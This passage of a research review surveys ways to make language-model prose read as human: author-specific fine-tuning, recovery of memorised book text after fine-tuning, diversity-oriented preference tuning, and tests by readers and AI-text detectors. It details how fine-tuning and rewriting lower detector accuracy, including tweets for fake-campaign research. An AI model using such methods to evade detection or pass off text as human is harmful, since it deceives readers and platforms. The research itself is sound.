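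The first of these results adds little to the main one. Pangram scored almost all the human excerpts near 0 and almost all the prompted models' excerpts near 1, so its score mostly showed whether a human or a model had written the text. Dividing the odds by 6.3 is the same as multiplying them by 0.16, the odds ratio for fidelity in the table, and dividing by 7.5 is the same as multiplying by 0.13, the odds ratio for quality. After fine-tuning, nearly every text had a low score, which left very little variation to compare with readers' choices.

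The team then measured each excerpt's cliché density, the percentage of its words that belong to clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés, two of the researchers checked the list separately, and the team counted only the phrases that both accepted.

A mediation analysis estimates how much of the relation between two things passes through a third. In an invented example, flagged texts have a cliché density four points higher than unflagged ones, and each point lowers a text's log odds of winning by 0.08. Clichés then lower the log odds of flagged texts by 4 × 0.08 = 0.32. If flagged texts have log odds 2 lower in total, clichés account for 16% of the difference.

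For the prompted models, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the relation between detector scores and trained readers' choices. Three features of the text, including cliché density, together accounted for 25.4%, leaving about three quarters of the relation unexplained.

Prompted models won 27% of the comparisons on quality. If these shares apply to those judgements, then roughly speaking, removing the effect of clichés would raise that figure to about 30%, and removing the effect of all three features would raise it to about 32%, compared with the 58% that the fine-tuned models won.

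After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for 1.3% of the relation, too little to distinguish from zero. The relation itself had nearly vanished, so this figure doesn't show how many clichés the fine-tuned excerpts contained. The analysis is also correlational, because the team didn't remove the clichés from the prompted excerpts and ask readers to judge them again. The readers' own explanations are better evidence that clichés put them off. Other changes in the prose remain largely unmeasured. An obvious candidate is the preference for certain grammatical constructions that earlier studies found in post-trained models.

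### Short excerpts and borrowed voices

A 450-word excerpt can show a voice, but not whether the model can sustain it. The summary in the prompt also supplied the characters, the events and often their order, all taken from a published book by the author. The experiment therefore tests prose style, and a model that passes might still invent dull plots or lose track of its characters after ten pages.

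Because the study used only one excerpt per author, it also leaves open whether fine-tuning makes a model's outputs less alike. Readers in this study would not have noticed if a model trained on Han Kang wrote a hundred scenes with the same rhythm and the same few images.

The human competitors had a harder task than novelists usually do, because they were writing in another author's voice from a summary of that author's scene. They had 20 samples to learn from, plus whatever they had read before, while the fine-tuned model had trained on nearly everything the author had published. It is impressive for a model to imitate Ottessa Moshfegh better than an MFA student does, but it isn't evidence that readers would prefer the model's writing to the student's own fiction, or to Moshfegh's. Readers never compared the model's excerpts with the author's real passages for quality.

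The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is fairer but not perfectly controlled. The prompted results in the main table cover three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned results cover one model and 30 authors. Comparing results for the same author removes the difference in authors but still pools the three prompted models.

All the models are from 2024, and the default style has changed since then. A current model might need less correction or imitate better from a prompt, although in Gupta and Ishihara's tests, models from late 2025 still rarely passed for the person they were imitating. A current model might also respond differently to the same fine-tuning, because developers now put models through more post-training than GPT-4o had.

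Finally, the study asked readers which excerpt they preferred, but not which one a person had written. A preference for fine-tuned prose is therefore weak evidence that it reads as human. General readers chose the prompted models' excerpts on quality 57% of the time, although Pangram flagged nearly all of them. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI-generated text. The trained readers provide somewhat better evidence, because they had disliked the prompted excerpts for habits that people associate with chatbots. Such complaints were rare in the published examples after fine-tuning, although one reader still found overwrought similes in the excerpt that imitated Junot Díaz.

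### Books that fine-tuning brings back

The fine-tuned models may have succeeded by reproducing the author's own sentences. Two of the same researchers later helped to investigate this possibility in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand summaries into full passages, with almost the same instruction as in the reader study. They then tested the models on 81 books by 47 authors, using only books that were not in the tested model's fine-tuning data.

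A model received only a summary of each passage in a test book and wrote 100 versions of the passage. The researchers looked for runs of at least five consecutive words that also occur in the book, and discarded matches that the summary already contained. Their measure, coverage, is the share of the book's words that appear in at least one remaining run. For example, three separate runs of 5, 12 and 33 words in a 1,000-word book give a coverage of 5%.

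In the first experiment, which covered 15 authors, the models trained on some of an author's books and then wrote passages from another that they had not trained on. In the second, they trained only on Murakami's books and wrote passages from books by 32 other authors.

| | Average coverage | Share of the covered words in runs of 5 to 9 words | Share in runs of 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
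| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 7.4% | – | – |
| Fine-tuned models, compared with an unrelated book | 11.1% | – | – |
| Trained on the same author | 35.2% | 89.8% | 1.7% |
| Trained on Murakami, tested on other authors | 48.5% | 76.6% | 5.6% |

The second row shows how many short matches occur by chance when a model writes this much text. Most of the coverage in the third row also comes from runs of fewer than ten words, many of which are ordinary phrases. Because the measure pools 100 versions of every passage, it greatly overstates how much of any one version is copied.

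Some of the matches are too long to be accidental. The longest run in a single version was 467 words, from *The Hunger Games*. GPT-4o's versions of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* together covered 91.9% of the book, mostly in runs of 50 words or more. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never produced a run longer than 26 words from any of the 81 books.

The model that produced these passages was fine-tuned on Murakami, so it must have memorised them before fine-tuning. The higher average for other authors probably reflects the choice of books, which included bestsellers such as *Twilight*. Across the test books, coverage was strongly correlated (0.70) with the number of reader ratings on Goodreads.

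The choice of Murakami made little difference. Liu and colleagues repeated the second experiment with five random pairs of authors and got similar results. They also trained models on out-of-copyright novels by Virginia Woolf, then tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. These models recalled about as much as those trained on Murakami. Models trained on machine-written stories recalled very little, even though the task was the same. Liu and colleagues infer that training a model on text from its pretraining data restores its ability to recall other text from that data.

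A test on Llama 3.1 405B supports this. The base model's coverage reached 92.0%, while the instruction-tuned version's was between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. Fine-tuning on Murakami's books raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so post-training had evidently suppressed the memorised text without deleting it.

The same might be true of style. Base models can write prose that detectors classify as human, and fine-tuning on books may partly restore that ability as well as teach the model one author's manner. This would explain why two books were enough for Tulathimutte. But it is only an inference from experiments on memory and still needs to be tested, for example by having a model trained on Woolf write ordinary essays.

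### Whether copying explains the readers' choices

To guard against copying, Chakrabarty and colleagues left out the target passage and replaced any excerpt that repeated it. They also computed ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words two texts share in the same order. The fine-tuned excerpts scored between 0.16 and 0.23 against the original passages. For comparison, the summaries in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* scored an average of 0.19 against the passages they summarised. However, ROUGE-L can miss a copied sentence or two if the rest of the excerpt is different.

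In a second, more informative check, the researchers compared each excerpt with the author's complete works and counted the words in matching phrases. Searching the complete works matters because a model can copy from an unexpected passage. Liu and colleagues found that in about 40% of the cases where GPT-4o reproduced more than 20 words in a row, the words came from a different part of the book than the one the summary described.

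The matching phrases made up 0% to 10.2% of an excerpt, with a median of 3.6% across the 30 authors. Some matches repeat words from the request, which should not count as copying. The next table shows five authors for whom both studies used the same book. The middle columns are from Liu and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o, and the last is from the reader study.

| Book | Coverage over 100 versions | Longest run in one version | Matching phrases in the excerpt that readers saw |
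|---|---|---|---|
| Adichie, *Americanah* | 38% | 212 words | 7.8% |
| Whitehead, *The Underground Railroad* | 29% | 67 words | 9.2% |
| Díaz, *This Is How You Lose Her* | 24% | 55 words | 3.2% |
| Moshfegh, *My Year of Rest and Relaxation* | 32% | 42 words | 0% |
| Franzen, *Freedom* | 34% | 31 words | 3.0% |

The run of 212 words from *Americanah* includes Ifemelu's speech about race at a dinner party, which closely resembles the scene in the reader study's prompt. A model with the same training could therefore have recited much of that scene. But the excerpt that readers saw had only 33 matching words, divided among five phrases, so the team's screening seems to have worked.

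Five excerpts had no matching phrases, including those for Tulathimutte, Moshfegh and George Saunders. The fine-tuned models beat the human writers on fidelity for all but one of the 30 authors, so they must have won for at least four of these five and, by the same reasoning, on quality for at least three. The models can therefore get this result without literal copying, and with a median of 3.6%, copying can't explain much of it.

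Looser borrowing is harder to rule out. The fine-tuned excerpt for Junot Díaz mentions *fukú*, the curse at the centre of his novel *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*, although the scene comes from a different book. One trained reader gave the word as one reason for finding the excerpt faithful to Díaz. A model trained on all of an author's books can include many such references, and a count of matching phrases will miss most of them. Human imitators can do this too, but only if they know the books well. Borrowing of this kind would help more with fidelity than with quality, because readers judged fidelity with the real passage in front of them. The models' advantage was much larger for fidelity, but a better grasp of the author's style would produce the same pattern, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

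Because of the screening, the published excerpts also don't represent everything the models wrote. Chakrabarty and colleagues call verbatim repetition rare in their outputs, but Liu and colleagues found a lot of it when they generated 100 versions of each passage. They warn that people who fine-tune a model to write like a particular author may unknowingly publish that author's sentences.

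## Retraining for human-like or more varied prose in general

Fine-tuning a model on one author's books gives it a single voice to copy. Most people who want a chatbot to sound less like a chatbot have no author in mind, so a general remedy would have to learn from many writers, who share no single voice. The model can only learn how people tend to write in a genre and how much they differ from one another, which is harder to imitate and measure than one author's voice.

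### Tweets by many people

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tried this with tweets, as part of research into fake grassroots campaigns on social media. They collected 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022 on eleven controversial topics, such as Brexit and climate change. GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each tweet, and four models wrote a new tweet from each summary in a "casual, social media style". The researchers then fine-tuned the same models on 800 or 2,000 other tweets from 2019 on random topics, and repeated the test.

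To measure what still distinguished the models' tweets from people's, the researchers trained a separate classifier on labelled tweets from each model and from people. Half of the test tweets were human, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Classifier's accuracy | Before fine-tuning | After 800 tweets | After 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 85.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 83.7% | 80.3% |
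| GPT-4o Mini | 99.7% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 72.3% | 71.6% |

The first 800 tweets produced most of the drop, and GPT-4o came closest to human tweets. Prompting was less effective. When GPT-4o wrote ten variations on a human tweet, the classifier was still right 86.7% of the time. Human readers also found the fine-tuned model harder to spot, and their accuracy fell from 61.2% to 53.9%.

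Dawkins and colleagues compared features of the tweets using a measure that runs from −1 to 1. It is the chance that a randomly chosen tweet by the model has more of a feature than a randomly chosen tweet by a person, minus the chance that it has less. The researchers treated values between −0.1 and 0.1 as no real difference.

| Feature | GPT-4o before fine-tuning | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
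| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Capital letters relative to small ones | −0.15 | −0.18 |

In the researchers' main comparison, the fine-tuned model still differed from people only on the last three features. The model used too many hashtags before fine-tuning and too few afterwards. Tweets about #MeToo or Brexit probably have more hashtags than tweets on random topics, so the model may have learned its training tweets faithfully and still used too few.

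A further experiment suggests that fine-tuning removed the old style but that other features now made the model's tweets detectable. A classifier trained on the original GPT-4o's tweets was right only 50.5% of the time on the fine-tuned version's tweets, no better than guessing. But one trained on the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B's tweets reached 67.0% on the same tweets. The fine-tuned models therefore shared features that the original models lacked. These could be new signs of machine writing, or just traces of the 2019 tweets that the fine-tuned models all learned from.

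Tweets are also too short to show much difference in style, so a model that passes in one tweet might well not pass in an essay. If the errors were independent, an accuracy of 71.6% on one tweet would rise to about 99% for a majority verdict on 25 tweets from the same source.

### Whole novels

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write book-length prose, using about 6,000 out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. They work for Pageshift Entertainment, which has an interest in the result, but they have released the dataset and the models.

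A request of a few lines says almost nothing about the 100,000 words that should follow it, so the team put a plan in between:

1. Qwen3 models divided each chapter into scenes, summarised them in bullet points, and scored them for qualities such as pacing and the amount of dialogue.
2. They combined the scene summaries into chapter summaries, and these into a plan of the book with its story arcs, its characters and about 35 notes on its style.
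3. They wrote a request that a user might have made for such a book. The team varied the length and wording of these requests and added spelling mistakes to some.
4. Training reversed the order. Given the request, the model learned to write the plan and then the author's original text.

This is the same back-to-front method that Chakrabarty and colleagues used for single authors, with more layers. People wrote only 60% of the tokens in the dataset. Another 39% are plans, which the model also learns to reproduce, so it spends much of its training imitating Qwen's bullet points. The plans and the prose have separate headings, which may help keep the two styles apart.

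The team started from a base model, Ministral 3 14B Base, reasoning that assistants are trained to be direct and truthful, while novels need liars and withheld information. They still found signs of assistant training in it. Although they had trained it only to write books, it solved about half the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, when given an instruction-style prompt. The team suspects that the base model's developers had included instruction examples in its training, and plans to use an older or purpose-built base model next time.

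For the evaluation, the models wrote first chapters for 360 requests, most of them in modern genres and a third for fan fiction. A language model then extracted facts about each chapter, and fixed rules determined whether it passed each of seven tests from narrative theory. One test was whether an important question remained open at the end. Zierstek and colleagues didn't ask a language model for an overall verdict because they consider such models unable to tell good writing from bad.

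Their model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and Claude Opus 4.8, another leading model of the time, on four. Opus 4.8 did better at keeping a character's goal active, making the initial situation clear and controlling the point of view. On the open question, their model passed 32.2% of the time, while the other two passed less than 8% of the time.

The tests support the claim that this training makes a model more likely to withhold information, a habit that assistants lack. They measure little about prose style, because a chapter could pass all seven while full of participial clauses and stock words such as "tapestry". The main comparison also leaves out the Ministral model without this training, which might have left its mysteries unresolved too. Each test evaluates a single chapter, so a model that wrote nearly the same chapter every time could pass.

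That last risk applies here because, to sharpen long passages, the team trained the model until its continuations had low entropy, meaning that it concentrated its probability on few options. This may make each book more coherent, but it works against variety between books.

### Rewriting a model's text as a person's

A second model can also correct the first one's prose. In *Please Make it Sound like Human*, Paneru (2026) had two Llama models rewrite human passages in a formal, AI-like style, then trained other models to turn the results back into the originals. Paneru used 25,140 pairs of short passages for training and 1,390 for testing.

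Paneru compared BART-large, a 406-million-weight model originally trained to repair damaged text, with Mistral 7B, a chat model 17 times its size. The table shows per-passage averages for some of the study's eleven features.

| Feature | AI version | BART-large | Mistral 7B | Human original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 41.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 50.8 |
| Letters per word | 5.84 | 5.09 | 5.16 | 5.09 |
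| Variety of vocabulary | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.510 | 0.783 |
| Contractions | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Commas | 3.38 | 2.58 | 4.43 | 2.66 |
| Variance of sentence length | 18.4 | 46.9 | 56.5 | 37.1 |

Paneru scores each feature by how far the rewriting moved it towards the human average:

shift = (output − AI version) / (human − AI version)

A shift of 1 is a perfect match with the human average, and the study caps the score at 2. Mistral's average shift was 1.28 and BART-large's was 0.83. Mistral's is higher partly because five of its features went so far past the human average that they reached the cap, so the higher number doesn't show that Mistral did better. Paneru warns that more change in such averages is not always an improvement, and the same warning applies to any remedy judged by counting tells.

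Mistral's main fault was writing too much. It corrected most of the excess commas in the AI versions, which had 8.1 per hundred words, compared with 5.7 in Mistral's versions and 5.2 in the human originals. Paneru reports that Mistral moved commas in the wrong direction, but this is true only of commas per passage.

Paneru attributes BART-large's success to its earlier training in repairing text. The study can't establish this, because Mistral might just have needed more training. BART-large trained on all the pairs five times, while Mistral trained for at most 500 steps of eight examples each, less than a sixth of one pass through the pairs.

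The gap between the AI and human text is also partly artificial, because the prompt for the AI versions forbade contractions and casual expressions. A model that learns to reverse the effects of this prompt learns to make formal text less formal, which may not help with a current chatbot's default style. Matching averages is also a weak test, since a set of passages can match the human average for every feature without including any that a person would write.

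Paneru's measures compare the rewritten text with the human original but don't assess factual accuracy. For *I tested popular AI humanizers*, a Tom's Guide reporter tried several commercial rewriting tools and found that they filled clear sentences with odd synonyms and sometimes changed facts. The test was informal, but it shows that making a text less typical of a model can also make it worse.

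### Matching the spread of human answers

None of these three studies measures how much repeated answers to the same request vary. Skobelev and colleagues measured this using their collision ratio, a model-to-human measure of sameness, but not in prose.

If 60 people answer a survey question, 40 with yes and 20 with no, 54.8% of all pairs of different people agree. If a model gives yes a probability of 0.8, two of its answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The collision ratio is 0.68 / 0.548, or about 1.24, so the model is somewhat too uniform.

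The researchers trained adapters for four small chat models on answers to three large social surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and gave a question with its possible answers. With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1, the human level, on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B started close to the human level, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 early in training before it recovered.

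The researchers repeated the experiment with programs that people had written to solve coding problems. To measure similarity, they represented each program as a tree of its parts and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Training on human programs moved all four models towards the human level of variety. Before training, the two Qwen models had produced too much variety and the two Gemma models too little.

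A formula in the paper explains why training can err in either direction. For one context, let p be the list of human probabilities and b the average error of the trained models, taken over many training runs. Then

average model collision − human collision = variance + |b|² + 2 p · b

The variance measures how much the training runs differ from each other. Neither it nor |b|² can be negative, so both push towards uniformity. The last term can have either sign. If people choose between two answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the collision chance is 0.58.

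| | First run | Second run | Variance | \|b\|² | 2 p · b | Difference from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that started out undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Model that started out favouring the first answer | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Partly trained models keep some of their starting habits. A chatbot that has already narrowed its output to the most common answer resembles the case in the second row, so a little fine-tuning on human text may leave it much less varied than human writing.

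The models answering the survey chose from a short list, so a few thousand examples could show them the human proportions fairly well. No dataset could do that for all the ways to begin a story. The paper's limit on the difference between the two collision chances, the square root of the divergence, also becomes less useful for longer texts, because a text's divergence is the sum of its tokens' contributions. If each token contributes only 0.01, a text of 500 tokens has a divergence of 5. The limit is then about 2.2, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1, the average contribution would have to be below 0.00002.

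A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a model writes about the same things as people, either. If people always write about either dogs or horses, half the time each, and a model about either lighthouses or clocks, the ratio is exactly 1. A measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) catches this by also comparing the model's texts with the human ones:

MMD² = similarity within the model's texts + similarity within people's texts − 2 × similarity between the two

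The first two terms are the collision chances under a chosen measure of similarity. If two stories count as identical when they share a subject and as unrelated otherwise, MMD² in the example is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1. It would be 0 if the model wrote about each subject as often as people do.

The web essay *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026) uses MMD and two other measures to argue that ordinary SFT fails to capture the distribution of its training texts. It proposes an alternative method, demonstrates it on a model of 14 billion weights, and reports that the detector Pangram scored a sample of 100 outputs as entirely human, though that score doesn't measure variety. Skobelev and colleagues' results don't contradict the essay's claim about SFT, because a model can match the spread of answers to a survey question and still be far from matching the spread of essays.

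### Changing what preference tuning rewards

Preference tuning narrows the range of a model's outputs, and several researchers have tried to counter this by changing the training objective or the examples to give more weight to rare, good answers.

Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO objective and change how the pairs of answers are chosen. The model writes a pool of answers to one request, and a reward model scores them. A threshold then divides the good answers from the bad. The preferred answer in the training pair is the most unusual of the good ones, and the rejected answer is the most ordinary of the bad ones. Here is an invented pool of ten story openings:

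| Opening | Number in the pool | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A storm at sea | 5 | 0.9 |
| A letter with no stamp | 1 | 0.8 |
| The hero wakes up | 3 | 0.4 |
| A list of weather statistics | 1 | 0.2 |

If developers pair the best answer with the worst, the model learns to prefer the storm opening, which it already writes half the time, to the statistics opening, which it hardly ever writes. With a threshold of 0.5, the new rule instead pairs the letter opening, which is good but underused, with the waking-hero opening, which is poor but overused. The model therefore learns to write more letter openings and fewer waking-hero ones. A higher threshold favours quality, and a lower one favours variety.

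In Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, this made the attributes of invented people 45.6% more diverse and stories 74.6% more diverse, while win rates for quality were similar to those of standard methods. Win rates compare one answer with another, so they don't measure whether both sound like a chatbot.

Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, change the objective. They give each text a deviation, δ, which is how much it differs from the other texts for the same prompt. The usual DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the model's implied score for the preferred text minus that for the rejected one, and σ turns this difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The new loss is

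−δ log σ(Δ)

where δ belongs to the preferred text. A win by an unusual text with a deviation of 0.8 counts four times as much as a win by a conventional one with a deviation of 0.2.

Their best model, with 8 billion weights, was about as diverse as a collection of human writing and similar in quality to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Quality was only slightly lower than with ordinary preference tuning. A human evaluation supported the approach, so this is the preference-tuning result most relevant to creative prose.

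The earlier calculation of the optimum implies that the new loss could overcorrect. Suppose a conventional story and an unusual one are equally good, so each wins half of their comparisons. With deviations of 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is lowest when the model behaves as if raters preferred the unusual story 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1). At β = 0.1, the optimal model multiplies the unusual story's probability relative to the conventional one by 4¹⁰, about a million. A model trained to the optimum with fixed deviations could therefore collapse onto the story that used to be rare. Stopping well before the optimum avoids this, as does remeasuring rarity as the model changes.

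*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen et al., 2025) trains models without preference data. It uses more than 90 tasks in which many answers are valid, ranging from differing human opinions to draws from numerical distributions. The model sees examples from one distribution and learns to produce more, following the spread of answers the context implies. On datasets not used in training, the tuned models often covered the valid answers and matched their proportions better than both the base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Most of the training tasks resemble the surveys much more than they resemble fiction, so the gain in prose is less certain than with Chung and colleagues' method.

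Other researchers add terms to the SFT objective to preserve variety. Skobelev and colleagues name three such methods but found that plain SFT was enough for their own tasks.

### Models built for writing

Developers of commercial models disclose much less. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 gained a reputation for good creative writing, and its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes how Moonshot trained it on tasks with no checkable answer. The model compares pairs of its own answers against written criteria, and its choices become the reward. To keep its judgement from drifting, Moonshot also trains the judging model on tasks whose answers can be checked. Some of the criteria forbid chatbot habits, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good.

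Moonshot also sampled at a high temperature early in reinforcement learning and lowered it later. Its report says early exploration matters for tasks such as creative writing. A model can be rewarded for an unusual opening only if it sometimes writes one. These choices are plausible reasons for better prose, but the report doesn't isolate their effect on style. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, credits careful work on the data or the training pipeline, but he is inferring this as an outsider.

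OpenAI has also trained a model for creative writing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has trained a language model specifically for creative writing*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a story by the model about AI and grief and called it the first AI writing to have really struck him. The company had not decided when or how to release the model. One story chosen by the developer shows what the model can do at its best, but not how it usually writes or how much its stories resemble one another.

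A newer model comes from a laboratory that regards the sameness of AI prose as a training problem. Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) found it less predictable, but not necessarily better at writing. This is one critic's opinion, but it fits the other evidence. Methods that train for diversity reward a model for being different, but readers want differences that improve the text.

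### What retraining can cost

A small experiment shows how removing tells can damage a model in ways that counting tells does not detect. In *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out*, Kannike (2026) fine-tuned a chat model with 4 billion weights on 161 answers. Kannike scored texts with a program that counts habits such as em dashes, lists of three and "not X, but Y", and weights each habit by how bad it is. Human writing usually scores below 15 per 1,000 words.

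| | Original model | Intermediate version | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score per 1,000 words | 121 | 9.9 | 12.5 |

The version with the best score wrote opinion pieces with no opinion, invented studies, and had a new habit of joining sentences with ", which". To fix this, Kannike added a second filter that checked whether each answer did what the prompt asked. The released version answered all 30 factual questions correctly and matched the requested genre and length as often as the original did. It still invents names and places, and Kannike describes its voice as plain to the point of being flat.

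This is modest evidence that a model can lose its tics and still follow instructions. The test had only 40 writing prompts, and Kannike wrote the scoring program. Antislop's results also suggested that a carefully limited change to the weights does less harm than ordinary DPO on the same examples.

Larger changes may have greater drawbacks. Zierstek and colleagues' model follows the request closely at first, but loses much of it by the time it writes the prose. A score from 0% (not at all) to 100% (fully) measures how closely each stage follows the previous one.

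| | Original fiction | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Request to short preview of the book | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| Preview to full plan | 54.2% | 28.1% |
| Full plan to first chapter | 39.2% | 31.1% |

Later chapters also followed their own plans less closely, with scores falling from 73.1% for the first chapter to 50.8% for the last one evaluated. The team considers this insufficient for reliable book-length writing. These figures don't show that training on novels weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, because it started as a base model and the team didn't run the same test on an assistant with the same weights. A plan for an entire novel is also much harder to follow than an ordinary request. The trained model can't replace a chatbot, since it accepts a single request and then writes a book.

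A developer who wants an assistant that writes human-like prose might therefore train on human prose first and add the assistant's skills afterwards, but the later training could bring the default style back. The best evidence for this comes from two Olmo models. Karouzos and colleagues found that, in the smaller model, DPO removed most of the variety that broader examples had restored. Li and colleagues found that, in the larger model, DPO moved the style of the stories further from that of the human authors.

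Neither case is a direct test, because the earlier stage was ordinary SFT with a lot of model-written text. Some stylistic habits do survive later training. The grammatical patterns that student models learned from DeepSeek-R1 were still detectable after preference tuning and reinforcement learning. But those patterns came from another chatbot, so the later rewards were unlikely to discourage them. Habits learned from human prose might be less likely to survive under a reward model that scores jargon and vagueness highly. A direct test would train a model on human prose, then measure its style before and after assistant training. Dawkins and colleagues stopped after training on human prose, as did Zierstek and colleagues.

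## Whether the result passes as human: readers, detectors and stylometry

Saying that a model's prose reads as human may mean that people believe a person wrote it, that detectors don't flag it, or that its style falls within the range of human writers. A text can pass one of these tests and fail another because they use different evidence. Readers rely on signs they have learned to notice, detectors check for resemblance to the model-written text their developers used, and stylometry compares habits of style, often over many texts.

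For all these tests, the false-positive rate is the share of human texts that a test attributes to a model, and the detection rate is the share of model-written texts that it catches. We need both to judge a test, since one that called every text human would have a false-positive rate of zero but would catch no model-written texts.

### Practised and ordinary readers

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the Associated Press and *Scientific American*. For each of these, a 2024 model wrote a counterpart from the title, subtitle, length and publication. They hired nine native English speakers to label articles as human or AI and explain why, without telling them whether they were right.

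Four of the nine readers rarely used chatbots, or didn't use them for writing. In a batch of 60 articles, they flagged 57% of the model-written ones and about 52% of the human ones, which is hardly better than guessing, although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five, who often used chatbots to write or edit, caught 93% of the model-written articles in the same batch and wrongly flagged 3% or 4% of the human ones.

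These five readers judged all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong only once, when most of them thought a person had written an article by OpenAI's o1-pro. On average, each reader was right about 91% of the time. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 99.1% of the time, so voting can account for most of the near-perfect result. The readers also looked for different things, which helped.

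| Cue | Share of explanations | What the practised readers noticed in model-written articles |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Stock words such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | Lists of exactly three, "not only … but also" |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | No mistakes |
| Originality | 24% | Safe content without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22% | Speakers who all sound like the article |
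| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation and irrelevant detail |

The less experienced readers treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than models, when the opposite is true. For one batch of articles, the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the usual marks of AI writing. One of the five practised readers, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, caught none of the 30 model-written articles in that batch, though the majority still got the whole batch right.

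The study shows that very good readers exist, but not how common they are. Russell and colleagues found one outstanding reader in a first group of five, then recruited four people with similar backgrounds.

The cues ordinary readers rely on can also stop working when a model changes. In Dawkins and colleagues' study of tweets, cues that had helped readers recognise the original model's output misled them after fine-tuning.

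Ordinary readers are therefore easy to fool. Fooling a panel of practised readers would be much stronger evidence that a model's prose passes as human, but Russell and colleagues tested their panel only on text from prompted models. The trained readers in the author fine-tuning experiment read fine-tuned prose, but nobody asked them who had written it.

### How detectors work and how often they err

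A predictability method uses an ordinary language model to calculate how likely each token of a text was, given the tokens before it. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), the simplest version averages the logarithms of these probabilities and takes a high average as a sign of AI. A text whose tokens typically had a probability of one in five therefore looks more like a model's than one whose tokens typically had a probability of one in twenty. Binoculars, a more refined version, compares the text's unpredictability with how unpredictable one model's predicted tokens are to a second, related model. This partly allows for subjects on which any writer's text would be hard to predict.

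A trained classifier learns to distinguish human from model-written text using labelled examples. GPTZero and Pangram both work this way. Pangram's developers pair human texts with very similar model-written ones so that the classifier can't rely on differences in subject.

*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compares classifiers with predictability methods on answers written by people, ChatGPT and the small model Mistral 7B. Its main measure is the chance that a detector gives a random model-written text a higher AI score than a random human one. Guessing would score 50%. Classifiers scored at least 99.4% on texts like those they had learned from, but did worse on a different dataset. Predictability methods scored about 91%.

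Detectors that rely on predictability work much less well when a model rewrites human text than when it writes from scratch. *Humanized but Still True* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark in which two such detectors caught 91% to 94% of text that models had written from scratch, but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten. In the paper's own test on American government prose, the two detectors scored 37% and 39% on rewrites by 2026 models, which is worse than guessing. The prompt had asked for exaggeratedly AI-like prose, so a practised reader would probably have recognised the rewrites easily. The original author's facts and names may have kept the rewrites hard to predict.

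Two studies from late 2026 measured the error rates of commercial detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram with ordinary chatbots on 36,427 documents from 24 datasets. The chatbots received only a document and a request to judge it. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's developer. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested an earlier version of Pangram on scientific abstracts. For this test, 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduced each abstract to its key points and wrote these out again.

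| Detector | Task | Human texts wrongly flagged | Model-written texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | Documents written entirely by a model | 0 of 9,687 | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | The same documents | 1 of 9,687 | 97% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | Rewritten abstracts | 1 of 5,000 | 20% to 94%, depending on the model |

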